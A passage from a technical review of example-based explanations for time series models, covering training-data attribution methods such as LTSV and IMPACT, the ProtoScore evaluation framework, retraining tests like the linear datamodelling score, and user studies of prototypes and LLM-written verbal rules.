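In their second application, Wang and colleagues trained a forecaster on a subset of the channels and tested it on all of them. They ranked the channels by self-influence and kept channels at regular intervals along the ranking. On road traffic data with 862 channels, iTransformer had a mean squared error of 0.395 when trained on 30% of the channels selected this way, the same as when trained on all of them. Random selection of 30% gave 0.403. With 5% of the channels, the gap was wider, with an error of 0.419 for selection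 by self-influence and 0.450 for random selection.

Choosing only the most influential channels did not work well. Wang and colleagues say that picking channels at regular intervals in the ranking worked because similar channels tend to have similar self-influence. If so, the ranking mainly helps avoid picking near-duplicates, and a high score does not mean that the forecaster needs that channel.

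### LTSV: one gradient step on a foundation model

Calculating and inverting the Hessian is impractical for a foundation model with hundreds of millions of parameters. LTSV, the method in *Lightweight Time Series Data Valuation on Time Series Foundation Models*, replaces this calculation with a small experiment:

1. Measure the pretrained model's loss on a set of other data, called the context.
2. Train the model for one step on a single block, typically of 100 time points.
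3. Measure the loss on the context again. The reduction is the block's score.
4. Restore the original parameters and repeat for the next block.

As in TimeInf, each time point gets the average score of the blocks that contain it. The score of a longer sample is the average of its points' scores.

For a small step of size η, the reduction in loss is approximately

η ∇L(context, θ) · ∇L(block, θ)

This is one term of TracIn. The paper presents it as an approximation to the influence function, but its proof replaces the parameter change that involves H⁻¹ with a gradient step. The two scores are proportional in general only if the loss has the same curvature in all directions.

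Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The context gradient is (1, 1) and the block gradient is (1, −2). Leaving out constant factors, the one-step score is their dot product, 1 − 2 = −1, so the block appears harmful. The influence function divides each term by the curvature, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the block appears helpful. High curvature means that the rest of the training data tightly constrain the second parameter, which the one-step score ignores.

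The experiments depart further from the formula because they use the Adam optimiser instead of a plain gradient step. If Adam starts afresh for each block, its first step moves nearly every parameter by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example, the score would then be 1 − 1 = 0. (The experiments also used weight decay, which this calculation omits.)

LTSV also differs from leave-one-out retraining in what it measures. The researchers made sure that the foundation models had not seen the datasets before, so a score predicts how useful a block would be for further training, rather than what the block contributed to a model already trained on it.

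LTSV works fairly well for selecting data. Three foundation models, Time-MoE, Time-LLM and MOMENT, were each fine-tuned on five datasets. In all 15 cases, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring half of the data gave a lower squared error than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring half. In nine cases, the top half also gave a lower error than the full dataset. On the electricity data, for example, Time-MoE's error was 0.851 with the top half, 1.276 with the bottom half and 0.978 with the full dataset. The tests did not include a randomly chosen half for comparison.

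A second experiment, which did include random selection, used scores from Time-MoE to choose 20% of the data for training three smaller forecasters. The chosen data gave a lower squared error than random data in all 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset. It did better than data chosen by applying the influence function to the small forecaster itself in seven combinations and worse in eight. A developer could therefore score a dataset once and reuse the scores for several models.

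The paper cites the similar errors as a sign that LTSV agrees with the influence function, but two methods can choose different blocks and still produce equally accurate forecasters. The paper does not report how well the two methods' scores for individual blocks correlate. In a test with blocks of 75 steps, even the lowest-scoring fifth of the electricity data gave a smaller error than a random fifth (1.722 vs. 1.831), so the scores do not always separate good data from bad.

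In tests on models ranging from 300 parameters to 200 million, LTSV's run time grew almost in proportion to model size, while the influence function's grew nearly with the cube of model size. The influence function's times for the two foundation models are estimates from a subset of the data, because the full calculation would have taken too long.

This comparison uses the slowest form of the influence function, which inverts the Hessian explicitly. Zhang and colleagues describe two faster forms. One drops the Hessian, as LTSV does, and they applied it to a transformer with about 300,000 parameters. LTSV also has to recompute the loss on the context after every step, so its run time depends on the size of both the context and the model.

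### TimeSHAP scores inputs, not training data

The LTSV paper lists TimeSHAP (Bento et al., 2021) among the methods for valuing time series data and cites it as the source of its own "Shapley" baseline. This confuses two uses of the Shapley value, a formula that divides a result among several contributors by averaging how much each one adds when it joins the others in different orders.

TimeSHAP attributes a model's output to parts of one input, such as its time steps and channels. It keeps the trained model fixed, replaces parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, measures the contributions of training items, which requires training a model on many different subsets of them.

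TimeSHAP is a feature attribution method that scores parts of the model's input, so it cannot identify influential training weeks. For a load forecast, it might show that yesterday evening's demand raised the forecast for tomorrow, but that demand may never have been in the training data. The LTSV paper does not explain how TimeSHAP produced values for training data, so the paper's Shapley results are hard to interpret.

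### Influence as a tool for repairing training data

Other researchers use influence scores as one step in preparing data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Task-oriented Time Series Imputation Evaluation via Generalized Representers*, study how to fill gaps in a record. This is a common problem: in one collection of building energy data, fewer than 10% of the series are complete. Two methods may fill the same missing hour with different values, and the usual way to judge them is by their distance from the true value on test gaps. Wang and colleagues ask instead which value would make the trained forecaster more accurate:

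gain = test loss after training with the first value − test loss after training with the second

If the gain is positive, training on the second value should give a lower test loss than training on the first. To avoid retraining for every missing hour, the method approximates the gain by multiplying the difference between the two values by an estimate of how strongly the test loss depends on the value at that hour. This estimate comes from approximating the neural network with a kernel model, whose forecasts are sums over training items weighted by their similarity to the input. Each item's contribution is therefore explicit, as with representer points. A developer can then combine several filling methods by choosing the better value at each time step.

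The calculation treats the filled value only as a target. Wang and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that errors in inputs usually matter less than errors in targets. In the five-value series, suppose the 3 was a filled value and the alternative is 0.5. Changing it only as a target lowers θ from 0.583 to 0.500, while changing it as an input too lowers θ to 0.529. In this example, the simplification gets the direction of the change right but overstates its size.

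OATS, a method from January 2026, uses influence to steer the generation of synthetic training data. Tracing a forecast to a synthetic series cannot show an operator a real precedent, because the series does not record a past event.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, use influence to train an anomaly detector. Their setting assumes a few labelled anomalies and many other windows that developers treat as normal, although some of them contain unnoticed anomalies. The method has four steps:

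1. Train a first detector and estimate the influence of each training window on the validation loss.
2. Relabel the supposedly normal windows that appear harmful as anomalies.
3. Take the normal windows that help least, and shift their latent vectors in the direction that would most increase the validation loss if they kept the label "normal". Label the results as artificial anomalies.
4. Train the final detector on all of these.

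Relabelling a training window has twice the estimated effect of removing it. In a simplified version of the loss, switching a window's label between normal and anomalous exactly reverses its gradient. Removing the window subtracts its original gradient, and relabelling it also adds the reversed one.

With ten labelled anomalies per class and 2% hidden anomalies in the training data, IMPACT had the highest AUC on all eight datasets, leading the best competitor by 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points. On the ECG data, it reached 67.0% and the best competitor 65.8%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either result. When all the labelled anomalies came from a single class, IMPACT also had the highest average on the ECG data, at 62.5% compared with 61.6% for the best competitor.

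The relabelling rule is risky because it applies to every supposedly normal window with a harmful score. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training items add up to zero, and so do their estimated influences on any test loss. In the five-value example, the scores of the four pairs add up to zero, apart from rounding. Unless every score is zero, some items must therefore appear harmful even if the data contain no errors. In load data, these could be accurate records of a rare holiday, and relabelling them would train the detector to report that holiday as a fault.

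### From useful data to the explanation of one forecast

Nearly all tests of these methods measure whether the scores help to clean or select data. An operator who wants to know why the model predicts a peak tomorrow evening instead needs to see the past days that led to that prediction. The block formula in TimeInf can rank training blocks by their influence on one prediction because it accepts a single test block. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with one plot of the most helpful and most harmful training blocks for a stretch of electricity use, and observe that the method picks up the periodic pattern. Many blocks in such a series share that pattern, so the plot does not establish that the model depends on these particular ones.

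A method can select training data well and still explain single forecasts incorrectly. The selection tests add up or average influence over many forecasts, so errors can cancel. Suppose training on one week in March lowers the error of Monday's forecast by 3 and raises the error of Tuesday's by 1. A method that estimates a reduction of 1 for each day gets the total reduction of 2 right, and a developer who relies on it will correctly keep the week. But an operator who uses it to explain Tuesday's forecast will wrongly conclude that the week improved it.

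Retraining the model without the highest-ranked days can test the explanation of one forecast. The test also needs runs that leave out the same number of randomly chosen days, with several random seeds, to show how much the forecast changes anyway. A handful of training runs is manageable for a small forecaster, but even one may take too much compute for a foundation model.

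## Whether the examples shown are faithful to the model

Retraining can refute the claim that a certain week led to a forecast, but it has no bearing on the claim that two weeks are alike. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, therefore needs a separate test for each claim:

| What the display implies | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
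| Resemblance: the model treats the example and the input as alike | Measure their distance in the model's latent space and compare it with distances to the rest of the archive | Many stored series are closer |
| Computation: the model used the example to produce this output | Change the example inside the finished model and recompute the output | The output stays the same |
| Causation: the output depends on the example having been in the training data | Train again without it, with several random seeds | The output changes no more than after leaving out random items |

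### Taking a prototype out of a finished model

Existing benchmarks for time series explanations mostly don't test whether the examples shown are faithful to the model. *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) measures faithfulness by replacing some of the input's values and checking whether the change in output matches the importance scores of those values. This works only for explanations that score parts of the input. The benchmark includes two methods labelled example-based, Native Guide and TSEvo, but both produce counterfactuals, not prototypes or influential training data.

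Höllig and colleagues describe a problem that also affects prototypes. Testing whether a value mattered requires replacing it with something neutral. Black pixels may work in a photograph, but a zero in a time series can itself be an anomaly. For their synthetic data, they therefore draw the replacements from the process that generated the series.

Splitting a prototype network's score into separate terms can hide a prototype's influence, because it takes zero distance as the point of comparison. In the earlier heartbeat example, the network classified the beat as abnormal with a lead of 2.9 points. The beat's squared distance from the abnormal prototype was 1, and each unit of that distance takes 0.6 points off the lead. If an engineer deletes this term, the lead rises to 3.5, as if the prototype had counted against the verdict. But deleting the term is the same as setting the distance to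 zero, which places the input exactly at the prototype. If the engineer instead inserts the average squared distance of the training beats, say 7, the lead falls to −0.7 and the network returns "normal". Compared with an ordinary beat, then, this beat was classified as abnormal because it was close to the abnormal prototype.

### The nine scores of ProtoScore

ProtoScore, the framework in *From Confusion to Clarity*, scores prototype methods automatically, so developers can discard poor explanations before they pay for a user study. It encodes the dataset and uses k-means to cluster the latent vectors of each class, trying 2 to 15 clusters. It then calculates nine scores, from 0 (poor) to 1 (good), and averages them with equal weight.

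Two of the scores use the silhouette, which compares an item's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is high when clusters are compact and far apart. All distances are Euclidean and measured in the latent space.

| Score | What the program calculates |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of items that the model puts in the same class as their decoded prototype |
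| Consistency | exp(−average distance between the model's prototypes and those of other models trained in the same way) |
| Continuity | exp(−average distance between an item's nearest prototype before and after adding slight noise to the item) |
| Contrastivity | Average distance between prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | Silhouette of the prototypes within their clusters |
| Compactness | exp(−0.08 × (number of prototypes − 1)) |
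| Confidence | exp(−average distance from an item to its nearest prototype) |
| Input completeness | Share of clusters with a prototype that is closer to the centre than the average member is |
| Cohesion of latent space | Average silhouette of the clusters |

The researchers did not measure correctness on synthetic data with known prototypes, because a model that fits its data badly would then score poorly even if the explanation described that model accurately. They chose Euclidean distance because it is easy to interpret and because cosine similarity ignores how far apart two points are. They left out completeness, the degree to which an explanation covers the model's whole reasoning, arguing that built-in prototypes satisfy it by design.

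### Perfect correctness without a representative prototype

The main demonstration compares two methods on ECG200, a dataset of 200 single heartbeats, 133 of them normal. MSP is the prototype network of Gee and colleagues. MAP is the method of Obermair and colleagues, which generates prototypes with an autoencoder for a separate classifier. The researchers trained five models per method for different lengths of time, with four prototypes in each:

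| Method | Passes through the data | Classifier's loss | Correctness | Input completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 3 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MAP | 30 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| MAP | 70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| MAP | 200 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| MAP | 250 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| MSP | 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| MSP | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
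| MSP | 10 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| MSP | 50 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| MSP | 200 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

MAP has the higher totals, at 0.65 to 0.68 compared with 0.56 to 0.64, and the paper concludes that it produces better prototypes. However, the whole difference comes from the input completeness score, and the other eight scores average 0.66 for both methods. The ranges come from five models trained for different lengths of time, so they do not show how much the totals vary between repeated runs.

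Three of the MSP models have a correctness of 1.00 and an input completeness of 0.00. To see how this can happen, suppose the latent space has one dimension, the normal beats cluster around 2 at an average distance of 0.5 from the centre, and the classifier returns "normal" for everything above 0. A prototype at 5 gets the same class as all the normal beats, so correctness is perfect. But it lies six times as far from the centre as the average beat, so it does not represent the cluster, and its decoded curve may not resemble any heartbeat in the dataset.

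A classifier can reach a correctness of 1.00 without learning anything, because if it returns "normal" for every input, every heartbeat gets the same class as its prototype. The first MSP model may be close to this. Its classification loss of 0.64 is the same as the loss from always giving "normal" a probability of 66.5%, the share of normal beats in the dataset.

An explanation can be faithful even if its input completeness is zero. MSP computes the class from the distances to its prototypes wherever they lie, so a prototype outside every cluster can still affect every output. The score is a reason for a cardiologist not to read the decoded curves as typical heartbeats, but it concerns the data rather than the model's computation.

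### Properties that the scores do not test

Correctness does not show that the model relied on a prototype. In a dataset with two classes, an engineer could swap each displayed prototype for any other curve the model puts in the same class without changing correctness.

ProtoScore ranks MAP above MSP, even though MAP's classifier never compares a heartbeat with the prototypes and MSP's always does. MAP's correctness rose from 0.69 to 0.88 while its classifier's loss stayed at 0.57, so the improvement probably reflects better decoded curves rather than a closer link to the classifier. The argument that completeness holds by design does not apply to MAP, because its prototypes are not part of the classifier.

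Another weakness of the formulas that use exp(−distance) is that their results depend on the scale of the latent coordinates. If a developer doubles all the coordinates and adjusts the decoder and classifier to compensate, every input keeps its class, nearest prototype and displayed curve. But the distances double, so a confidence of 0.60 drops to 0.36. Dividing the coordinates by 10 instead would raise it to 0.95. Consistency and continuity change in the same way, and contrastivity grows in proportion to the scale. The other five scores stay the same because they use counts or ratios of distances.

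An average distance has no upper limit, but the paper's scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the software may rescale them in a step that the printed formulas omit. Distances also tend to depend on the number of latent dimensions, which was 20 for MAP and 4 for MSP.

To check the tool, the researchers added noise to 3% of the series in a synthetic dataset. For models trained on the clean data, correctness, continuity and confidence fell by up to 3 percentage points each. The scores fell as expected, but the researchers did not test an explanation known to be unfaithful. One could create such an explanation by attaching one model's prototypes to another model with the same accuracy. The researchers warn that a high total score can hide low correctness.

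### Predicting the results of retraining

For training-sample attribution, the usual test is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, describe it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the items.
2. For one test input, add up the attribution scores of the items in each subset.
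3. Train the model on each subset several times with different random seeds, and average its output or loss on the test input.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the sums and the averages, then repeat for other test inputs and take the mean.

An LDS of 1 means the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they don't help predict the order. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and between 5 and 100 training runs for each, so a single evaluation took at least 500 runs. In a more direct test, they took test items that the model had classified correctly, removed the top-ranked training items, retrained the model and checked whether it now misclassified the test items.

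The small model "next = θ × current" from the earlier sections shows what the LDS measures. Its training pairs (4, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 1.5) had influence scores of −0.041, −0.010, 0.075 and −0.023 for the new pair (2, 1.4). There are six ways to keep two of the four pairs:

| Pairs kept | Sum of influence scores | Loss on the new pair after training |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 3) | 0.065 | 0.360 |
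| (1, 3) and (3, 1.5) | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| (4, 2) and (1, 3) | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| (2, 1) and (3, 1.5) | −0.033 | 0.160 |
| (4, 2) and (2, 1) | −0.051 | 0.160 |
| (4, 2) and (3, 1.5) | −0.064 | 0.160 |

The subset with the highest sum has the highest loss, when it should have the lowest. The rank correlation, with the sign set so that 1 is perfect, is only 0.03. If the subsets contain three pairs instead of two, the same scores give a correlation of 1.00. The pair (1, 3) helps as long as enough other pairs keep θ low. With only (2, 1) to balance it, θ rises to 1.0 and the forecast overshoots.

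Influence scores can accurately predict the effect of removing one training example yet be wrong about the effect of removing many. Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects of single removals closely matched the results of retraining a logistic regression on handwritten digits. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates sums of individual scores, although training examples can have joint effects that such sums cannot capture.

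Random variation between training runs also lowers the LDS, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. If λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and R is the number of runs per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

On a standard image dataset, λ was 3.43. At that value, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.24 with one training run per subset and 0.39 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer training runs, but they tested it only on images and text.

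### Retraining tests for time series

No published work appears to report an LDS for an attribution method designed for time series. The library by Deng and colleagues provides trained models for computing the LDS, but its closest setting to a numerical series is music generation. Zhang and colleagues run the most similar test, retraining a forecaster without its most helpful blocks of training data, but this tests average influence rather than the explanation of a single forecast.

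Overlapping windows would complicate the test. If an analyst randomly drops half of the windows in the hourly load record, nearly every hour stays in the training data because other windows also contain it. The retrained models would then be so similar that differences between seeds could hide the differences between subsets.

Dropping half of the days at random, along with every window that touches them, has the opposite problem. A 192-hour window touches at least eight days, so fewer than one window in 250 would remain. Dropping whole months avoids both problems, but it cannot verify the score of a single day.

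### Finding anomalies requires less than explaining a forecast

Researchers more often test attribution methods for time series by using them to detect anomalies. Wang and colleagues, for example, say their anomaly detection and forecasting results validate the accuracy of ChInf's influence estimates. Bae and colleagues caution that it is often unclear how such tasks relate to the effects of removing data.

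The benchmark by Deng and colleagues shows that attribution methods can help find labelling errors without being faithful to the model. They trained 5,000 copies of a small neural network on images of digits, leaving out a different image each time. No attribution method predicted well how these omissions changed the network, but most did better than chance at finding images that had deliberately been given wrong labels.

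Across all the neural networks in the benchmark, representer points beat chance at finding wrong labels but not on the LDS. Grad-Cos beat chance on the LDS but failed to do so at finding wrong labels. It scores two items by the cosine of the angle between their gradients, so every item has a self-influence of exactly 1, and self-influence cannot be used to find wrong labels.

Anomaly detection with TimeInf or ChInf likewise uses only self-influence. A method that estimated the self-influence of every window perfectly, but assigned random numbers to the influence of one window on another, would find anomalies as well as a perfect method. The past weeks it listed as influencing tomorrow's forecast would still be arbitrary. Good results at finding anomalies, such as TimeInf's, therefore don't show that a method explains individual forecasts correctly.

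### Rain gauges inside and outside the training data

Two studies from 2026 measure how training data affects forecasts without using attribution scores. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) studied Chronos, a foundation model whose training files are public. The files include daily records from some American rain gauges but not from others in the same network. The researchers took about 300 windows from each group, covering the same years, and confirmed value by value that 299 windows from the first group were in the files. The median gauge missing from the files was 39 km from one included in them.

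Chronos received 512 days from each window and forecast the next 64. Its forecasts were slightly worse for the first group at all four model sizes, with a loss 3.7% higher in the 46-million-parameter version, for instance. They should have been better if having the record in its training data helped. Five models from other families, whose published training data do not list these gauges, also forecast the first group less accurately, so the difference probably comes from the rainfall.

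After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues conclude with 97.5% confidence that any advantage is below about 5% of the loss, or below 5.7% if nearby gauges are treated as related. These limits assume that the adjustment covers all relevant differences between the groups. An advantage of 5% would still matter, since it corresponds to about 10% more probability on the observed values. The study could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5% or more.

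A nearest-neighbour search over the training files would return the input's own record as a perfect match. The study found no measurable benefit from training on the same series, so this match is not the complete explanation of a good forecast that it might seem. A series can also be in the files without being used often in training. The researchers estimate that Chronos was trained on each day of these records about once in unmixed form, and almost never on a whole test window.

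One experiment tested how much exposure it takes to affect a model by planting copies of other rainfall windows in a small dataset and continuing to train six models on it. The smaller of the two Chronos models fitted the copied windows noticeably better after seeing them 20 times, and the larger one after 8 to 10 times. TimesFM needed 9 or 10 exposures and Lag-Llama 80, while Moirai showed no effect after 320.

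TimesFM also improved on windows when its training data included near-copies of them, or blends of them with other series, but not the windows themselves, so training series that resemble the input did affect its forecasts. The effect was small in Chronos, but Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which retraining Moirai without a benchmark's training data worsened its results on most of the affected datasets.

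The result of any retraining test depends on the error measure. In one rainfall forecasting study, about 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was usually zero. On a common error measure, the 46-million-parameter model scored 0.6398, the same as a forecast of no rain. An analyst who used that measure would find that the training examples had almost no influence, whatever the model had learned.

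### The same forecast after training on later years

In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary whole years of training data rather than one series. They use five kinds of financial forecasting model that other researchers had trained from scratch for each year, on daily share returns up to the end of that year. To forecast the American stock market in 2010, they give the same past returns to the models trained on data up to 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2012. The last three were trained on data from the period they forecast, which would count as cheating in an ordinary test.

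The forecasts changed considerably. In one comparison, moving the end of the training data forward by a year reversed the predicted direction of the market in 27.9% of months. With American training data, the later models had a higher squared error in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon. The median increase was 5.9% of the error of a simple historical average. But when the training data also included companies from other countries, the later models did better in 12 of 20 combinations.

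Chen and colleagues explain the losses with an exact formula. If e is the error of the original forecast and D is the change in the forecast, then

reduction in squared error = 2eD − D²

Suppose the market returns 5% and the original forecast was 3%, so the error e is 2 percentage points. Raising the forecast by 1 point reduces the squared error by 3, while raising it by 5 points overshoots and increases the squared error by 5. Raising it by 4 points, to 7%, leaves the squared error the same. An attribution score based on the loss would then be zero, even though the training data moved the forecast by 4 points. An operator who asks why the forecast is 7% needs the effect on the forecast itself.

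The added year may not be the only cause of these changes, because each model comes from an independent training run. But random differences between runs are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Adding a year that ended before the forecast date reduced the average error, measured as a percentage of the historical average's error, by 0.7 points, whereas adding the following year increased it by 5.7 points.

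## Whether examples help people

An example can be faithful to the model and still not help the person who sees it. The reverse also happens: in the experiment by Obermair and colleagues, people classified series most accurately with decoded curves that the classifier never used. Only studies with people can show whether a display helps, and such studies can measure four different outcomes:

- preference: which explanation people like, trust or find easy to use
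- prediction: whether they can tell what the model will output, which researchers call forward simulation
- decisions: whether they diagnose or plan more accurately with the explanation than without it
- error detection: whether they notice when the model is wrong

Success on one of these does not imply success on another. Suppose a heartbeat classifier is right about 80 of 100 beats, and a display of similar beats persuades a cardiologist to follow the classifier every time. She then diagnoses 80 beats correctly. The display improves her decisions if she would have got 70 right alone, but makes them worse if she would have got 90 right. Either way, she may like the display, yet she catches none of the classifier's 20 errors.

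### Preference, and reading an explanation

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar and colleagues asked lay people on a crowdsourcing platform to compare explanations of neural networks for images, text, audio and sensor signals. People preferred explanation by example for every task except judging the sentiment of a text, where they preferred highlighted words. This suggests that people would be willing to look at examples, but it isn't evidence that they would learn anything true about the model from them.

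*ProtoTS* forecasts electricity load as a weighted sum of prototype curves. In its user study, researchers showed 24 people forecasts and explanations from ProtoTS and two other interpretable forecasters, in random order. Some questions had right answers, such as which season the forecast day most likely belonged to. Participants answered 77% of these correctly with ProtoTS, 64% with TFT, which displays attention weights over the input time steps, and 62% with N-BEATSx, which splits a forecast into components such as trend and seasonality. They also filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. ProtoTS scored 73, N-BEATSx 39 and TFT 30.

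These questions test whether people can read the explanation. A participant might conclude from a summer-like curve that the day is in summer, but the season is an input that a grid operator already knows. Participants did not have to judge whether the forecast was plausible or decide how much power to buy. The questions also suit ProtoTS, whose curves tend to correspond to seasons and holidays. Every forecast came with an explanation, so the study does not show how many questions people could have answered from the forecast curve alone.

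Eini Porat and colleagues interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that forecasts heart rate. Each clinician saw three sets of example forecasts: one chosen at random, one by ProtoDash and one by the researchers' own method, INSIGHTS. The INSIGHTS set prompted the widest range of comments, including the only ones about how the model handles oscillations. One clinician noticed a bias towards the three most recent time steps, which is consistent with the model's decay parameter. Clinicians who began with one of the other sets made many new observations when they reached the INSIGHTS set, but a clinician who saw the INSIGHTS set first learned nothing new from the others.

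The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever set of examples they saw, even the random set, which taught them almost nothing, so their trust was a poor measure of how much they had learned. They also said they could not fully understand individual forecasts without knowing which inputs mattered. Three interviews are too few to generalise from, but the clinicians' observations are more informative than a satisfaction score because an engineer can check them against the model.

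### Predicting what the model will do

Eini Porat and colleagues also ran an experiment with 103 people, which they advertised mainly to science and engineering students. The model predicted each stock price as the previous price plus some noise. Participants studied six windows that either INSIGHTS or ProtoDash had selected, along with the model's forecasts. Then, in each of four questions, they saw a price history with three possible forecasts and had to pick the one that came from the model they had studied.

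The 49 people shown INSIGHTS windows chose correctly 77% of the time, and the 54 shown ProtoDash windows did so 68% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, so people can learn to recognise a very simple forecaster from six examples. It is less certain that people learn better from INSIGHTS windows than from ProtoDash windows (p = 0.08). Both groups did well on two questions, and the INSIGHTS group did about 20% better on the other two. The experiment had no group with randomly chosen windows, so it does not show that careful selection is necessary.

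In *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024), Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues tested whether people find a classifier easier to predict when prototypes are combined with other kinds of help. The 65 volunteers were informatics students and researchers with, as far as the team knew, no background in time series classification. Each series covered one day, and each dataset had two classes: winter or summer for Italian power demand, and weekday or weekend for pedestrian counts in Melbourne's Chinatown and for a car charging station.

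One group saw three real prototypes per class. A second group also saw counterfactuals from Native Guide, the method that copies a stretch from the nearest series of the other class. A third could also change individual points of a curve and watch the classifier's output respond. All three groups then guessed the classifier's output for ten real series per dataset, without being able to look back at the prototypes. The table shows how often they were right:

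| Group | Power demand | Pedestrians | Car charging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 70.2% |
| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9% | 81.3% | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and editing | 60.2% | 76.2% | 55.7% | 64.0% |

The extra help did not improve predictions overall. It seemed to make them worse, but that is less certain because the paper gives a spread of 14 to 20 points around these overall averages. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know how to use the extra information. Someone who edits curves may also find exceptions to a rule of thumb and abandon it, even though it works for most series. All groups spent about 16 minutes on the experiment, so those with more tools had less time for each.

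The choice of test series may also have contributed. Counterfactuals and editing show people where the classifier's output changes, but the test used real series, many of which may lie far from the decision boundary. If so, people who had learned about borderline cases would have had little chance to use that knowledge.

The study had no group without explanations either. Guessing would give about 50%, but participants may already have known something about weekday and weekend traffic, so the prototypes may not account for the whole difference between 50% and 70%.

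The car charging data also show why predicting a model is different from making good decisions. That classifier was right on only 57% of days, whereas always answering "weekday" would be right on five days out of seven (71%). A participant who learned to predict the classifier perfectly would also have learned to repeat its mistakes.

### Pictures in place of signals

*Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration* argues that even a novice can follow a prototype model's reasoning if they understand how the input resembles the prototypes. That is often difficult with raw signals. A nurse can recognise a photograph of someone climbing stairs, but probably not the accelerometer and gyroscope traces that a smartwatch records during the climb.

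PIP, the network by Ghods and Cook that displays prototypes as sketches, is one response to this problem. Users can draw the sketches themselves before training. Ghods and Cook compared PIP with another prototype model and a decision tree. The 35 participants were 19 people from science and engineering, ten clinicians and six others. They rated how easy the raw signals and the models were to interpret, and they used each display to reproduce the model's classifications in a timed task. With PIP they were faster and more accurate, and they found the model easier to understand. But the researchers had drawn the sketches, so the experiment does not test whether people benefit from drawing their own.

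It is also unclear what participants understood. PIP shows a similarity score beside each picture, so a nurse can usually reproduce the model's answer by naming the picture with the best score, without looking at the signal. The picture then works much like a written label. That may be enough for using the output, but it does not help the nurse judge whether the signal supports that output.

### Prototypes turned into verbal rules

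Another response is to keep the curves and tell people what to look for in them. In 2026, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, a joint study by researchers in Bergen and Valencia, used a large language model to write such instructions:

1. They trained a classifier, MiniRocket, and grouped the training series by the class it assigned to them.
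2. From each group they selected three real series as prototypes, using a clustering method based on DTW.
3. They gave plots of these prototypes to GPT 5.1 and asked for short rules that distinguish the classes.

In the rules for the pedestrian data, series of one class begin at a moderate level and then drop sharply, while those of the other begin close to zero and stay nearly flat. The rules for the ECG200 heartbeats are harder to apply. In one class, the curve recovers slowly after an early valley and "often" has a bump near the end, while in the other it recovers quickly and then "tends to drift downward".

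Twenty people, mostly computer science graduate students, took part in the experiment. Each predicted the classifier's output for ten series from each dataset, with prototypes alone for one dataset and prototypes plus rules for the other. The researchers varied the order and the pairing between groups. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Measure | Prototypes | Prototypes and rules |
|---|---|---|
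| Correct predictions, pedestrians | 79.8% | 93.0% |
| Correct predictions, ECG200 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Confidence, both datasets | 2.90 | 3.94 |
| Confidence, ECG200 | 2.68 | 4.13 |

The rules clearly helped with the pedestrian data, where the classes differ in one short stretch. With the heartbeat data, accuracy rose by about two predictions in a hundred, while confidence rose by almost one and a half points. Martí-Pérez and colleagues warn that such explanations could make people overconfident when the stakes are high. In the interviews, participants complained mainly that words such as "often" were too vague for cases near the boundary between classes.

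Participants with more experience reading time series plots tended to predict more accurately (correlation 0.51), but experience with machine learning or explanation methods made almost no difference. Nearly all the participants had technical training, so the rules may work differently for nurses or customers of an energy company.

The experiment may also overstate how well automatically written rules work. The researchers generated three sets of rules per dataset and showed participants the set that GPT 5.1 itself had applied most successfully. For ECG200, the sets differed considerably in meaning from one run to the next.

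Language models also cannot replace human participants in such tests. On UMD, another benchmark dataset, GPT 5.1 predicted 38% of the classifier's outputs from prototypes and 92% from rules. People in an earlier study had already reached 96% with prototypes alone, so they had little room to benefit from rules.

The language model is given only the plots and their classes, so its rules describe differences between a few examples rather than how MiniRocket computes its output. A rule about the early part of the curve may predict the output well even if the classifier relies on a later part that usually varies with it. An engineer could test the rule by changing only the early part and rerunning the classifier.

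### Medical staff reading EEGs with a prototype beside them

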